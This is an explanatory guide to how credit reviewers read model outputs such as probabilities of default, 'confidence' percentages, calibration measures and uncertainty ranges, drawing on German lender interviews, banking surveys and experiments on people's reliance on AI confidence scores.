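# Training credit reviewers to interpret model confidence scores

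## How a loan application reaches a human reviewer

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. For small consumer loans, software often turns that estimate into a decision without anyone reading the file. Larger or harder applications still go to a reviewer. This is a loan officer, underwriter or risk analyst who sees a model's output and then decides the outcome or can change it.

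The application file that reaches a reviewer often includes a model's score. Depending on the lender, this may be a probability of default, a grade on an internal scale or a percentage labelled "confidence", and a reviewer who treats these as interchangeable will misjudge cases. Training reviewers to read these scores draws on fields including statistics, the psychology of judgement, banking law and research on how people work with AI. Few researchers have tested such training on credit staff, so much of the evidence comes from other occupations and from laboratory tasks.

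### From the form to the decision

In an illustrative case, a woman asks her bank for €10,000 over four years to replace her car. She fills in an online form with her income, rent, employer and existing debts. The bank adds what it already knows from her account and buys a score from a credit reference agency (in Germany, usually Schufa), which collects records of what people owe and whether they pay. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) lists payment defaults, credit cards and current loans among the inputs to this score. It also reports that applicants' mistakes on the form are a common obstacle to getting a loan, which is one reason branches keep staff at the front desk to help.

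The bank's model uses all this to estimate the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower fails to repay as agreed within a stated period, such as the next twelve months or the whole life of the loan. For the car buyer, the model gives a PD of 12% over the four years.

Whether 12% is too high depends on the lender. Each lender sets a cutoff, the PD above which its policy is to decline, and this bank's cutoff is 10%. The bank automates only the clear cases, because applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% are practically the same risk, and a fact missing from the form could easily move either of them across the cutoff. Its software approves anyone with a PD below 6%, declines anyone above 15%, and refers everyone in between to a reviewer.

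The car buyer's application therefore goes to a human reviewer. Declining her would agree with the cutoff, while approving her would be an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Declining an applicant with a comfortably low PD is also an override. A good reason for an override is additional information, meaning facts that are relevant to repayment and that the model's output does not already reflect. For example, the car buyer might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. A low salary on the form would be no reason to decline a different applicant whose PD is 8%, because the PD already reflects it.

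### What a wrong decision costs

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways, by approving someone who will not repay or by declining someone who would have.

A wrong approval costs the lender more per loan than a wrong rejection. Suppose the bank earns €600 on a €10,000 loan that the borrower repays, and loses €5,400 on one that goes bad, after collecting what it can. The profit from nine good loans then covers the loss on one bad loan, so the bank breaks even on borrowers with a 10% probability of default (PD) and sets its cutoff there. For the borrower, a wrong approval means a debt she cannot afford, with late fees, debt collectors and a damaged credit record that makes the next loan more expensive or impossible to get.

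If the bank wrongly declines an application, it loses the €600 and possibly the customer. The applicant may lose much more. She goes without the car or borrows from a lender that charges more, and if she needed the car to get to work, the harm can extend well beyond the loan.

Bad approvals are also easier to detect than bad refusals. A bank finds out about a bad approval when the borrower stops paying, but it almost never finds out that an applicant it declined would have repaid, because she never had the loan. This gap in the data, which statisticians call selective labels, makes it hard to evaluate both models and reviewers. Even when a borrower does default, that doesn't prove the approval was a mistake. Of a hundred borrowers with an accurately estimated 5% probability of default, about five will default, and approving each of them may still have been the right decision.

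Reviewers' personal incentives can also affect their decisions. Züger and colleagues point out that a reviewer whose bonus depends on forecast accuracy will probably be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on lending volume. They add that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the automated recommendation. Reviewers who have learned to interpret a PD correctly could therefore still follow it to protect themselves.

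### The path inside German lenders

Banks publish little about how they process applications, so Züger and colleagues pieced the process together from people who work in it or alongside it. After a literature search, they held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and non-governmental organisations. They then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, some of them in groups from a single institution. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs that ranged from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included people from debt counselling, law, financial research, Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin. As the work went on, the researchers refined a map of the people and systems involved and used it to list factors that influence the decision. They covered only consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Bank insiders told them that people play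 a larger part in decisions above that amount.

In the process they describe, the lender's system presents its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow means the system has no clear recommendation. When the light is yellow, the loan officer contacts a risk analyst under what banks call the "four-eyes" principle, and the analyst examines the application individually. The analyst can consider further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

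There is no recommendation in a yellow case, so an analyst who decides one isn't overriding anything. But analysts' authority extends beyond yellow cases. One expert in credit risk management told the researchers that an analyst may have reasons to approve a loan despite a poor rating, or to refuse one despite a good rating. The colour alone also doesn't show why a case is yellow. The probability of default might be close to the cutoff, or there might be too little data to estimate it reliably, and these situations call for different work from the analyst.

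Some of the most useful interviews concern applicants whose circumstances fit no field on the form. A business customer adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income and would always reject the application. Another banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The banker had assumed this was impossible until an employee said that the situation was understandable and that they should process everything by hand. Züger and colleagues propose calling this part of the job the "special case handling role", in which staff have both the ability to recognise a case that the system cannot represent and the authority to deal with it in another way.

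In both stories the reviewer had additional information in the strict sense, because the pension date and the temporary nature of parental leave are directly relevant to repayment, and the data fields could not record either fact.

Other interviewees described less reassuring examples of human judgement. The adviser who told the severance story complained that colleagues in the credit department turn down sound customers because the bank once had a default in the customer's industry. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. It is hard to tell what such a feeling adds, because it might come from something real that the employee noticed in conversation, from vivid memories of a single old default, or from prejudice.

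The interviews don't show how often each of these happens, because Züger and colleagues did not count yellow cases or overrides. They also did not check whether the loans that analysts approved were later repaid. People who have spent years in credit work have an interest in describing their judgement as indispensable, and most of the interviewees who spoke about it did. The study does show that lenders give reviewers real authority and that some applications need it.

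### Staff who said "AI" and managers who said "rules"

In the interviews, staff who worked closely with the recommendation system called it AI, but managers explained that it applied fixed if-then rules set by management and used no machine learning. Züger and colleagues add that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the technology could do.

The useful questions about a yellow case depend on whether the system applies rules or uses a model that has learned from past loans. If it applies rules, a reviewer can ask which one the applicant failed and whether it makes sense for that applicant. The retiring man failed a rule about current income, and once the analyst knows that, the case is nearly solved. If the system uses a model, there may be no single rule to find. It is then more useful to ask how similar borrowers have fared and whether the lender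 has had enough of them to know.

HIIG, the Berlin institute that ran the project, summarized it in *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). The summary warns that staff who don't understand how the systems work and where their limits lie may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. It recommends regular training on both topics for front-desk employees and especially for risk analysts. The warning is plausible, but it is an inference, because nobody in the project tested what individual reviewers understood or whether those who understood more made better decisions.

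### Where lenders use AI in 2026

The rule-based systems in the German interviews are at one end of a range. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on behalf of the European Central Bank (ECB), Machado (2026) said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey from a Cambridge research centre, found that 73% of traditional institutions and 76% of fintechs, the newer technology-based firms, are at least piloting classical machine learning. Common uses of that technology include credit underwriting, fraud detection and money-laundering checks, so neither figure gives the share of lenders that score applicants with AI.

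In 2025 the ECB held workshops with 13 banks chosen because they used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025) reports that ten of them used it for credit scoring. Those ten made up about two thirds of the supervised banks that reported having such a system in production, which implies a total of roughly fifteen large euro-area banks. About 110 banks reported to the ECB for 2024, according to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which also describes a strong increase over the previous year. These figures suggest that machine learning in credit scoring was growing fast from a low base, which fits what the German managers said about their own systems.

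The banks in the workshops mostly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a long series of yes-or-no splits. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to score credit. They often automated small retail loans from start to finish. For other loans, a person decided with the model's support, and people looked more closely at large amounts, complex products and risky applicants. These are the banks' own descriptions, and Singh and colleagues caution against generalising from so few banks. The ECB also found that banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" means. At some, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

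According to Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, traditional banks build human oversight into the process through credit committees, while people at fintech lenders often see only the cases that the system escalates. A fintech reviewer may therefore see only hard cases and have little chance to learn what an ordinary application looks like.

In business lending, some banks also use AI to draft the loan memo, the document that sets out the case for or against a loan for the people who will decide on it. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (late October 2026) describes banks that let AI score the borrower and draft the memo, often without updating their own rules. An undated survey in McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* found that memo drafting was among the most widely piloted uses of generative AI in credit.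 At the time of the survey, 27% of institutions were piloting systems to synthesise information for credit decisions, and none had fully deployed one. Bank Director's *What Every Bank Should Know About AI in Lending* mentions tools that also recommend terms, or approve loans within limits the bank has set.

An AI-drafted memo may draw on the same application data as the score. If the memo fluently supports the conclusion the score already implied, a reviewer could easily count the same evidence twice.

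People also make the final decision in some related tasks. Accounting advisers quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) said that banks use AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores and update the value of collateral, but not to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, are asking banks hard questions about AI in lending.

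### A case and a number

Machado argued in the same speech that the people who make decisions must understand what drives a model's outputs. This is harder when the model is usually right, because a reviewer who has seen it get fifty files right in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that bank leaders have started to worry about bored employees who no longer notice such models' mistakes.

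Suppose the next application is the car buyer's. Her file shows a probability of default (PD) of 12%, a cutoff of 10% and, on some systems, a second figure labeled "confidence: 88%". The reviewer has her employment contract and perhaps ten minutes. To decide, the reviewer has to know what the 12% measures, whether the 88% is new information or just 100% minus the 12%, whether the model's inputs already included her new job, and how much a fact like that should affect the decision.

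## What a confidence score can mean

The 88% in the car buyer's file may be her PD subtracted from 100%, in which case it adds no information. A reviewer can find out by checking whether the two numbers add up to 100% in each of a handful of files. But software makers use the word "confidence" for several unrelated quantities, some of which have nothing to do with repayment.

### Different quantities behind "92% confident"

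The simplest meaning of a confidence score is the chance of repayment. If a model estimates an applicant's probability of default (PD) at 8%, her estimated chance of repaying is 92%, and the reviewer can compare the 8% with the cutoff.

Other systems show the probability of whichever outcome is more likely. A probability of default (PD) of 8% and a PD of 92% both appear as 92%, so reviewers can't tell them apart unless the screen also names the outcome. Even a named outcome can mislead them, because a PD of 15% appears as "repayment, 85%" although a bank with a 10% PD cutoff should decline the application. Common software encourages reviewers to treat the more likely outcome as the decision. Unless its settings are changed, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, predicts that a borrower will default only when the PD reaches 50%. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision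 threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that this threshold is probably wrong for a set of German credit records in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one.

A confidence score can also be a distance from the cutoff. Some models produce a score that is positive on one side of a dividing line and negative on the other, and a vendor may rescale this to run from 0 to 100. Suppose a system with a 10% cutoff divides each applicant's distance from the cutoff by the largest distance possible on that side. An applicant with a PD of 0.8% is 9.2 points below the cutoff out of a possible 10, so she gets "92%". The car buyer is 2 points above it out of a possible 90, so she gets "2%". Such a score helps a manager decide which files need the most time, but it is not a probability, so nobody can calculate an expected profit from it.

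The number may come from the software that read the applicant's payslip. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines the confidence score of its document reader as the probability that a reading is correct. In its example, a firm flags any value taken from a tax document if the score for that value is below 95%. Veryfi, which sells similar software, reports two scores for each figure. One is the chance that the software recognised the characters correctly (371.56, not 871.56), and the other is the chance that it put the number in the right field. Software could read a salary correctly and still record gross pay as net pay. A low score of either kind is a reason to check the payslip, but a high score is not evidence that the applicant will repay.

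A system can also ask a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to rate its own confidence. AWS's *Assessment Feature*, part of a sample system for processing documents, instructs a language model to rate its confidence in each extracted field from 0 to 1 and describes 0.8 to 0.9 as high confidence. That instruction doesn't ensure that fields rated 0.92 are correct 92% of the time, so a lender would have to compare the ratings with corrected documents to learn how reliable they are. Other methods calculate a score from how closely a model's possible answers agree, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would score very well. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of these methods, argues that they measure how tightly the answers cluster, not the probability that they are correct.

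| What "92%" measures | What it implies | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment | The PD is 8% | Approve or decline, after comparison with the cutoff |
| Probability of the likelier outcome | The PD is 8% or 92% | The same, once the reviewer knows which outcome it refers to |
| Rescaled distance from a 10% cutoff | The PD is 0.8% or 92.8% | Which files need the most time |
| Reliability of a document reading | About 92 in 100 such readings are correct | Whether to check the document |
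| A language model's rating of itself | Nothing definite until someone has checked such ratings against results | At most, which answers to check first |

Some scores look like a probability of default but are not. *JevRisk* (2026) applied Jev, a language model designed to return probabilities, to people who had applied for loans from the lender Home Credit. Jev gave one applicant 0.52 on a question about difficulty repaying and 0.36 on a question about occupation, and the final risk score was 0.187. A second applicant got 0.20 and 0.05, and a final score of 0.010. In both cases the final score equals the product of the two answers. Multiplying them may be a sensible way to rank applicants, but it does not justify reading 0.187 as "18.7% of such people default."

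### Where the cutoff comes from

A PD becomes a decision only when the lender compares it with what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a bank earns €400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €3,600 on one that she doesn't. If *p* is the PD, the expected profit is

400 × (1 − *p*) − 3,600 × *p* = 400 − 4,000 × *p*.

The expected profit is zero when *p* is 400/(400 + 3,600), or 10%. The bank should approve below that point and decline above it. The car buyer's bank, with its €600 profit and €5,400 loss, has the same cutoff because only the ratio of profit to loss matters. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to use the probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

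If the bank approves 100 applicants with a PD of 15%, 85 repay and bring in €34,000, while 15 default and cost €54,000. The bank loses €20,000, so declining all 100 is the right decision for the bank even though 85 would have repaid. This is hard to accept for a reviewer whose screen shows "85% confident of repayment", because 85% confidence is enough for most everyday decisions.

The cutoff also depends on the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of how to train scoring models, calculates profit from the amount lent, the interest and the share of the debt that the lender loses in a default. Suppose the €400 is interest on a €4,000 loan, so the borrower owes €4,400. If the bank recovers only €400 of that, it loses €3,600. If it has collateral and recovers half the debt, €2,200, it loses €1,800, and the cutoff rises to 400/(400 + 1,800), about 18%, which makes the applicant with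 a PD of 15% a good customer.

A shortage of money to lend, by contrast, lowers the cutoff. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) takes into account that a lender that refuses one customer can lend to another. If 5% of applicants default, a loan to a randomly chosen applicant brings in €200 on average. A bank that can't serve everyone should then prefer applicants who are expected to bring in more than that, so its cutoff drops to a 5% chance of default.

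These calculations include only the lender's gains and losses, not the effects of a default or refusal on the borrower. They also depend on the PD being correct. If the model estimates 8% and the true probability is 12%, the bank loses an average of €80 per loan instead of earning the €80 it expected.

### Confidence from the base rate alone

In a market where 5% of borrowers default, a model could ignore the application form and put "95% confident of repayment" on every file. The score would be accurate on average, because about 95 in 100 borrowers would repay, but it wouldn't help a reviewer distinguish a reliable applicant from one who is about to go bankrupt.

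The 95% comes from the base rate, the share of all applicants in a group who default. When defaults are rare, a model would have high confidence in repayment even without knowing anything about the individual, so the reviewer should compare each applicant's PD with the base rate. In this market, an applicant with a PD of 10% is twice as likely to default as the average applicant, although "90% confident" sounds reassuring.

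Accuracy has the same weakness. A lender that approves everyone in this market is right 95% of the time. In *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, a study of short-term loans in the UK, Gadzinski and Castello (2022) warn that a model can be highly accurate but of little use when one outcome is much more common than the other.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

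A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often borrowers default, so that about 8 in 100 loans given a PD of 8% default. A single loan can't show this, because a borrower either defaults or doesn't, so the bank has to look at groups of loans. Suppose it takes 1,000 finished loans and sorts them by the PD the model gave at application.

| PD at application | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Observed default rate | Gap (percentage points) |
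|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 10 | 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 24 | 12% | 4 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 28 | 28% | 8 |

A reliability diagram plots the PD against the observed default rate. For a calibrated model the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. In this example they rise above the diagonal as the PD increases, which means that the model understates the risk of its riskier applicants. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its share of the loans:

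0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 percentage points.

The average error of 1.8 points understates the error near the cutoff, where reviewers work, because half of these loans are very safe ones that software would approve without a reviewer. Near the cutoff, the model is off by 4 points, and the bank is losing money on loans it expects to be profitable. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, is 8 points. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, used both measures on an image classifier for skin cancer before testing how people responded to its confidence. They found an ECE of 0.11 and a maximum error of 0.30, and reduced these to 0.06 and 0.14 by adjusting the model's output.

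Chance produces gaps too. In a group of 200 loans with a true risk of exactly 8%, anything from about 9 to 23 defaults would be unremarkable, so the 24 in the table are suspicious but don't prove much. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem using simulated companies whose true default probabilities could be calculated. Even those true probabilities showed some calibration error when tested on samples of outcomes across many subgroups.

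The simulation also let the researchers compare each stated probability with the company's true default probability, which a bank can never do. They gave 16 AI models short credit memos, along with 25 example memos that included the outcome. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities. In a separate test of two other models, both improved on the credit task when they saw more examples. A language model's stated PD can therefore be informative, especially if the model has seen outcomes from the population in question. Real files are messier than these memos, which were built from fixed phrases.

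A model's PDs can also match the default rate on average while being wrong for nearly every applicant. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes calibration on average, which only requires the mean PD to match the overall default rate, from calibration at every level of the PD. Suppose half the applicants get a PD of 6% and default at a rate of 2%, and the other half get 10% and default at 14%. The mean PD and the overall default rate are both 8%, so a lender that compares only those two figures would miss the errors in both groups.

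When the gaps follow a regular pattern, a lender can correct them by fitting a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) did this for a machine-learning model trained on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. On 56,311 later loans, the correction cut the ECE from 28.6 points to 5.9. For one applicant, a raw probability of 90% became 61%. The raw probabilities were probably so far off because training gave extra weight to defaults. This common technique helps a model learn from a rare outcome but tends to inflate its probabilities. Reviewers who see a percentage from such a model need to know whether anyone has corrected it.

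Corrected models are better calibrated on some data than on others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.5 points on simulated loans and between 2.1 and 4.7 points on real home-equity credit lines. The simulation included declined applicants, whose average predicted PD of 32–33% was close to the true 32%. A real lender can't check that group directly because it observes repayment only on the loans it approves, a problem known as selective labels.

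Correction can also do harm. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) reports that a flexible correction curve clearly improved a traditional scoring model on a small German credit dataset, but warns that the same method can turn the output of tree-based models into a series of steps and make the probabilities worse.

### Calibrated scores that separate applicants poorly

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants will default. Model A gives everyone the base rate, a PD of 5%. Model B gives 800 applicants a PD of 2%, and 16 of them default; it gives the other 200 a PD of 17%, and 34 of them default. Both models are perfectly calibrated. If a bank earns €400 on each repaid loan and loses €3,600 on each default, a bank using model A approves everyone and earns €200,000. A bank using model B declines the 200 riskier applicants and earns €256,000.

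Model B adds what statisticians call discrimination, in the neutral sense of telling cases apart. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. *JevRisk* reached 0.628 on the Home Credit applicants without training on their outcomes, compared with 0.587 for counting warning signs. Tiwari's model reached 0.711. A neural network scored 0.792 on applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, which still means it put about one in five pairs of defaulters and repayers in the wrong order (Alcarva, 2026, in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*).

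The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a good AUC and inaccurate probabilities. Alcarva's simpler model, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.734. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.162. Lower is better, and predicting the default rate of 15.2% for every applicant would score about 0.129. The model ranked these applicants well, but its probabilities were less accurate than the base rate. Tiwari's corrected model scored 0.1273, compared with 0.1327 for a constant prediction. This improvement of only 4% suggests that much of what determines repayment can't be predicted from a loan application.

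Grades and score bands also lose information. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that conventional US credit scores put borrowers with very different risks in the same band. Among borrowers whose credit score made them "subprime", those that the study's own model rated safer had a default rate of 17%, compared with 48% for those it also rated subprime. A reviewer who knows only the band can't tell these borrowers apart.

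### When a calibrated score stops being calibrated

Calibration describes past loans. If unemployment rises, applicants who report the same income and debts will default more often, and 12% of loans with a PD of 8% may default, even though the screen still shows 8%.

The default rate in the Lending Club data was 19.7% for loans from 2007 to 2016, 23.1% for 2017 and 15.8% for 2018. Tiwari counted only loans that borrowers had paid off or the lender had written off, so some of the movement may reflect which recent loans had already finished. The model ranked borrowers about equally well in 2017 and 2018, with AUCs of 0.709 and 0.711. But the 5.9 points of calibration error that remained after correction would be large for a bank with a cutoff of 10%. After an economic shock, a reviewer may still be able to trust the order of the applicants even when the predicted percentages are wrong.

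A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose that half the applicants with a PD of 8% are salaried and default at a rate of 5%, while the other half are self-employed and default at 11%. Together they default at 8%, so the reliability diagram for all applicants shows no error at that score. With a cutoff of 10%, however, the bank loses money on the self-employed, and it may be turning away good salaried applicants whose stated PD is just above the cutoff. Dai and colleagues point out that the base rate has the same limitation, since it can be right for all applicants together without being right for any group. To find such errors, the bank has to draw a separate diagram for each group, and small groups may have too few finished loans to give a reliable result.

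### Risk and uncertainty about the risk

Even when a PD of 8% is exactly right, nobody can say which borrowers will default. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes as randomness in the outcome. The 8% itself can also be uncertain, for example when it rests on very few similar borrowers rather than thousands. This is epistemic uncertainty, which the paper describes as limited knowledge of what produces the outcome.

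An uncertainty range expresses the second kind. Suppose two applicants both have a PD of 8%, but the range is 7% to 9% for one and 2% to 25% for the other. If the reviewer must decide immediately, and 8% is the best single estimate for both, the ranges make no difference to a bank that cares only about average profit, because it expects €80 from either loan.

The range matters once the reviewer can find out more about an applicant. A more exact PD wouldn't change the decision for the applicant at 7% to 9%, because the bank would still expect to earn €40 at 9%, but it might for the other applicant. Suppose there are 100 people like her, of whom 74 have a true PD of 2% and 26 have a true PD of 25%, for an average of 8%. If the bank approves all of them, it earns about €8,000. If a phone call or a bank statement could show which group each person belongs to, the bank would approve only the 74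 and earn about €23,700, so the enquiry would be worth roughly €156 per applicant. Real enquiries separate the two groups less reliably, but the gain could still cover the cost of half an hour of a reviewer's time.

Further enquiry is worthwhile when the range extends well to both sides of the cutoff and the reviewer can, at reasonable cost, obtain a fact that would show where in the range the applicant belongs. A wide range alone isn't a sufficient reason. A range of 12% to 40% is wide, but the bank declines at every point in it. A range of 9.5% to 10.5% does cross the cutoff, but the right decision is at most €20 better for the bank than the wrong one.

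Even an exactly correct PD can change when new facts come in. Some of the simulated memos that Dai and colleagues wrote left out the company's cash reserves. The probability they calculated from such a memo was exactly right for anyone who had only that memo, but someone who then learned that the company had plenty of cash should have used a lower one. Similarly, the car buyer's 12% may be a good estimate for people with her old salary, but her new contract could give the reviewer a reason to depart from it.

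### How systems measure their own uncertainty

One way to estimate a range is to build many models, each with different starting settings or a slightly different sample of past loans, and have them all score the same applicant. If their PDs run from 7% to 9%, the data determine the answer fairly well, but a spread from 2% to 25% means that small differences in the data have a large effect on it. Gadzinski and Castello used such an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the uncertainty of predictions for their UK loans.

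Reviewers can easily mistake agreement within an ensemble for evidence that a loan is safe or that its predicted PD is accurate. Ten models that all give a PD of 30% agree perfectly, but the loan is still high-risk. And if all the models were trained on data from years of low unemployment, they may agree on a PD that is far too low for a recession.

Conformal prediction instead produces a set of outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes it as a method that builds on a well-performing model the user already has.

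1. The lender chooses an error rate, say 10%.
2. It takes past loans that the model did not learn from and looks up the PD that the model gives each of them.
3. It finds the PD that 90% of the repaid loans stayed below (suppose this is 18%) and the PD that 90% of the defaulted loans exceeded (suppose this is 5%).
4. A new applicant's set includes "repay" if her PD is at most 18% and "default" if it is at least 5%.

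An applicant with a PD of 3% gets the set "repay", and one with a PD of 30% gets the set "default". The car buyer, at 12%, gets both, because the model can't rule out either outcome at the chosen error rate. In effect, the method sets two cutoffs on the PD scale with a referral zone between them, much like her bank's limits of 6% and 15%. But these cutoffs come from an error rate, not from the bank's profit and loss.

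Of the people who will default, at least 90% will have "default" in their set, and of those who will repay, at least 90% will have "repay" in theirs. This does not mean that 90% of the people with the set "default" will default. Among 1,000 applicants with a default rate of 5%, 950 will repay, and about 95 of them will have a PD above 18% and get the set "default". Only 50 applicants will default, so most of the people with that set would repay. The guarantee also assumes that new applicants resemble the past borrowers in step 2, and an economic shock can break that assumption.

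Step 3 treats repaid and defaulted loans separately because the ordinary version of the method, which uses a single limit for all loans, could be right 95% of the time by predicting "repay" for everybody when only 5% default. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared the two versions on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, of whom 22% defaulted. With a target of 90%, the ordinary version included the true outcome for only 57.7% of those who defaulted, compared with 90.3% for the version with separate limits.

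In the same data, sending unclear cases to a person cut the expected cost of decisions by 13.6% compared with a simple cutoff. The basic calculation assumes that the person is always right. That might be roughly true of a technician who can open a machine and find the faulty part, but a credit reviewer can't see from a loan application whether the applicant will lose her job next year. The paper estimates that review still saves money if people are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases. Credit reviewers may not be that accurate on files that are difficult because the outcome is uncertain.

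An empty conformal set, which Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal treat as a sign of an unusual case, is only a weak sign of one for loans. In the version they used, the set depends only on the PD, so a very strange application with a PD of 3% still receives a confident-looking "repay". A proper warning about unfamiliar cases requires comparing the applicant's details with those of the borrowers in the model's training data. The man in the German interviews who was living on a severance payment until his pension began might trigger such a warning, because few past borrowers had no income and a large sum in the bank. The warning would mean that his PD was a guess based on people unlike him, not that he was risky, and that the reviewer should rely more on the documents.

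Lenders can run a similar comparison on their applicants as a whole. Tiwari measured how far each input had moved since the training period, using a standard index in which zero means no change. The index for the share of available credit that borrowers were already using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. A shift like that is a good reason to recheck the predicted probabilities of default, though it doesn't prove they are wrong.

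### Applicants with thin credit files

Lenders call a credit file thin when it shows only one or two accounts or a short history of borrowing. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used records on 50 million US consumers from the credit bureau TransUnion to test how well a widely used credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14.

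The researchers included applicants who had been refused a mortgage by checking whether they fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. Both groups more often had thin files and past defaults on record, both of which made the score less informative. The researchers had to estimate income and ethnicity from other data, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

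Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave the smaller groups more weight and tried more complex algorithms, but the gaps in precision stayed almost the same. Adding records of payday loans made no difference. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap. Their estimates suggest that making the scores equally precise for everyone could shrink the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

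Noise can also make a score look biased. Blattner and Nelson found that people from different groups with the same credit score defaulted at different rates. In their simulations, the same pattern appeared when scores were noisier for one group but not systematically too high or too low, as long as the groups' underlying risks differed. When a score contains little information about a person, the best estimate of her risk stays closer to the average for her group, so the same score can indicate different levels of risk for different groups.

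For a reviewer, a PD of 12% on a file with one credit card therefore deserves different treatment from the same PD on a file with a dozen accounts. It may be the best available estimate in both cases, but there is more left to learn about the applicant with the thin file, so a year of rent payments or a confirmed employment contract is more likely to move that applicant's PD across the cutoff.

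## Experiments in which people were shown an AI's confidence

A reviewer can know what a confidence score measures and still use it badly, for example by overruling the model without having a better answer. Researchers have studied such mistakes mostly by paying members of the public a few dollars to judge census records, photographs of moles or loan applications. A large experiment with radiologists shows that professionals also misuse an AI's probabilities.

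### Following the AI selectively without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test in which 72 people guessed whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and for each fact, how many in ten people who shared it earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first alone and then with the AI's help, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct choice and lost two for each wrong one. Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people.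 The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it adopted the AI's answer significantly more often than those who couldn't. Below 80%, the two groups differed little. Participants who saw no confidence score followed the AI about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the score therefore made people more selective about when to follow the AI, but their final answers were no more accurate.

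Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. On high-confidence cases, they usually agreed with the AI anyway. Low-confidence cases were hard for people too, and their own judgement was no better than the AI's.

A confidence score can improve decisions only if the reviewer does better than the model on files where the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model is right on 90% of high-confidence files and 60% of low-confidence files, with equal numbers of each. A lender that always follows the model is right 75% of the time. If a reviewer decides all the low-confidence files instead, the total falls to 72.5% if the reviewer gets 55% of them right, and rises to 80% if the reviewer gets 70% right.

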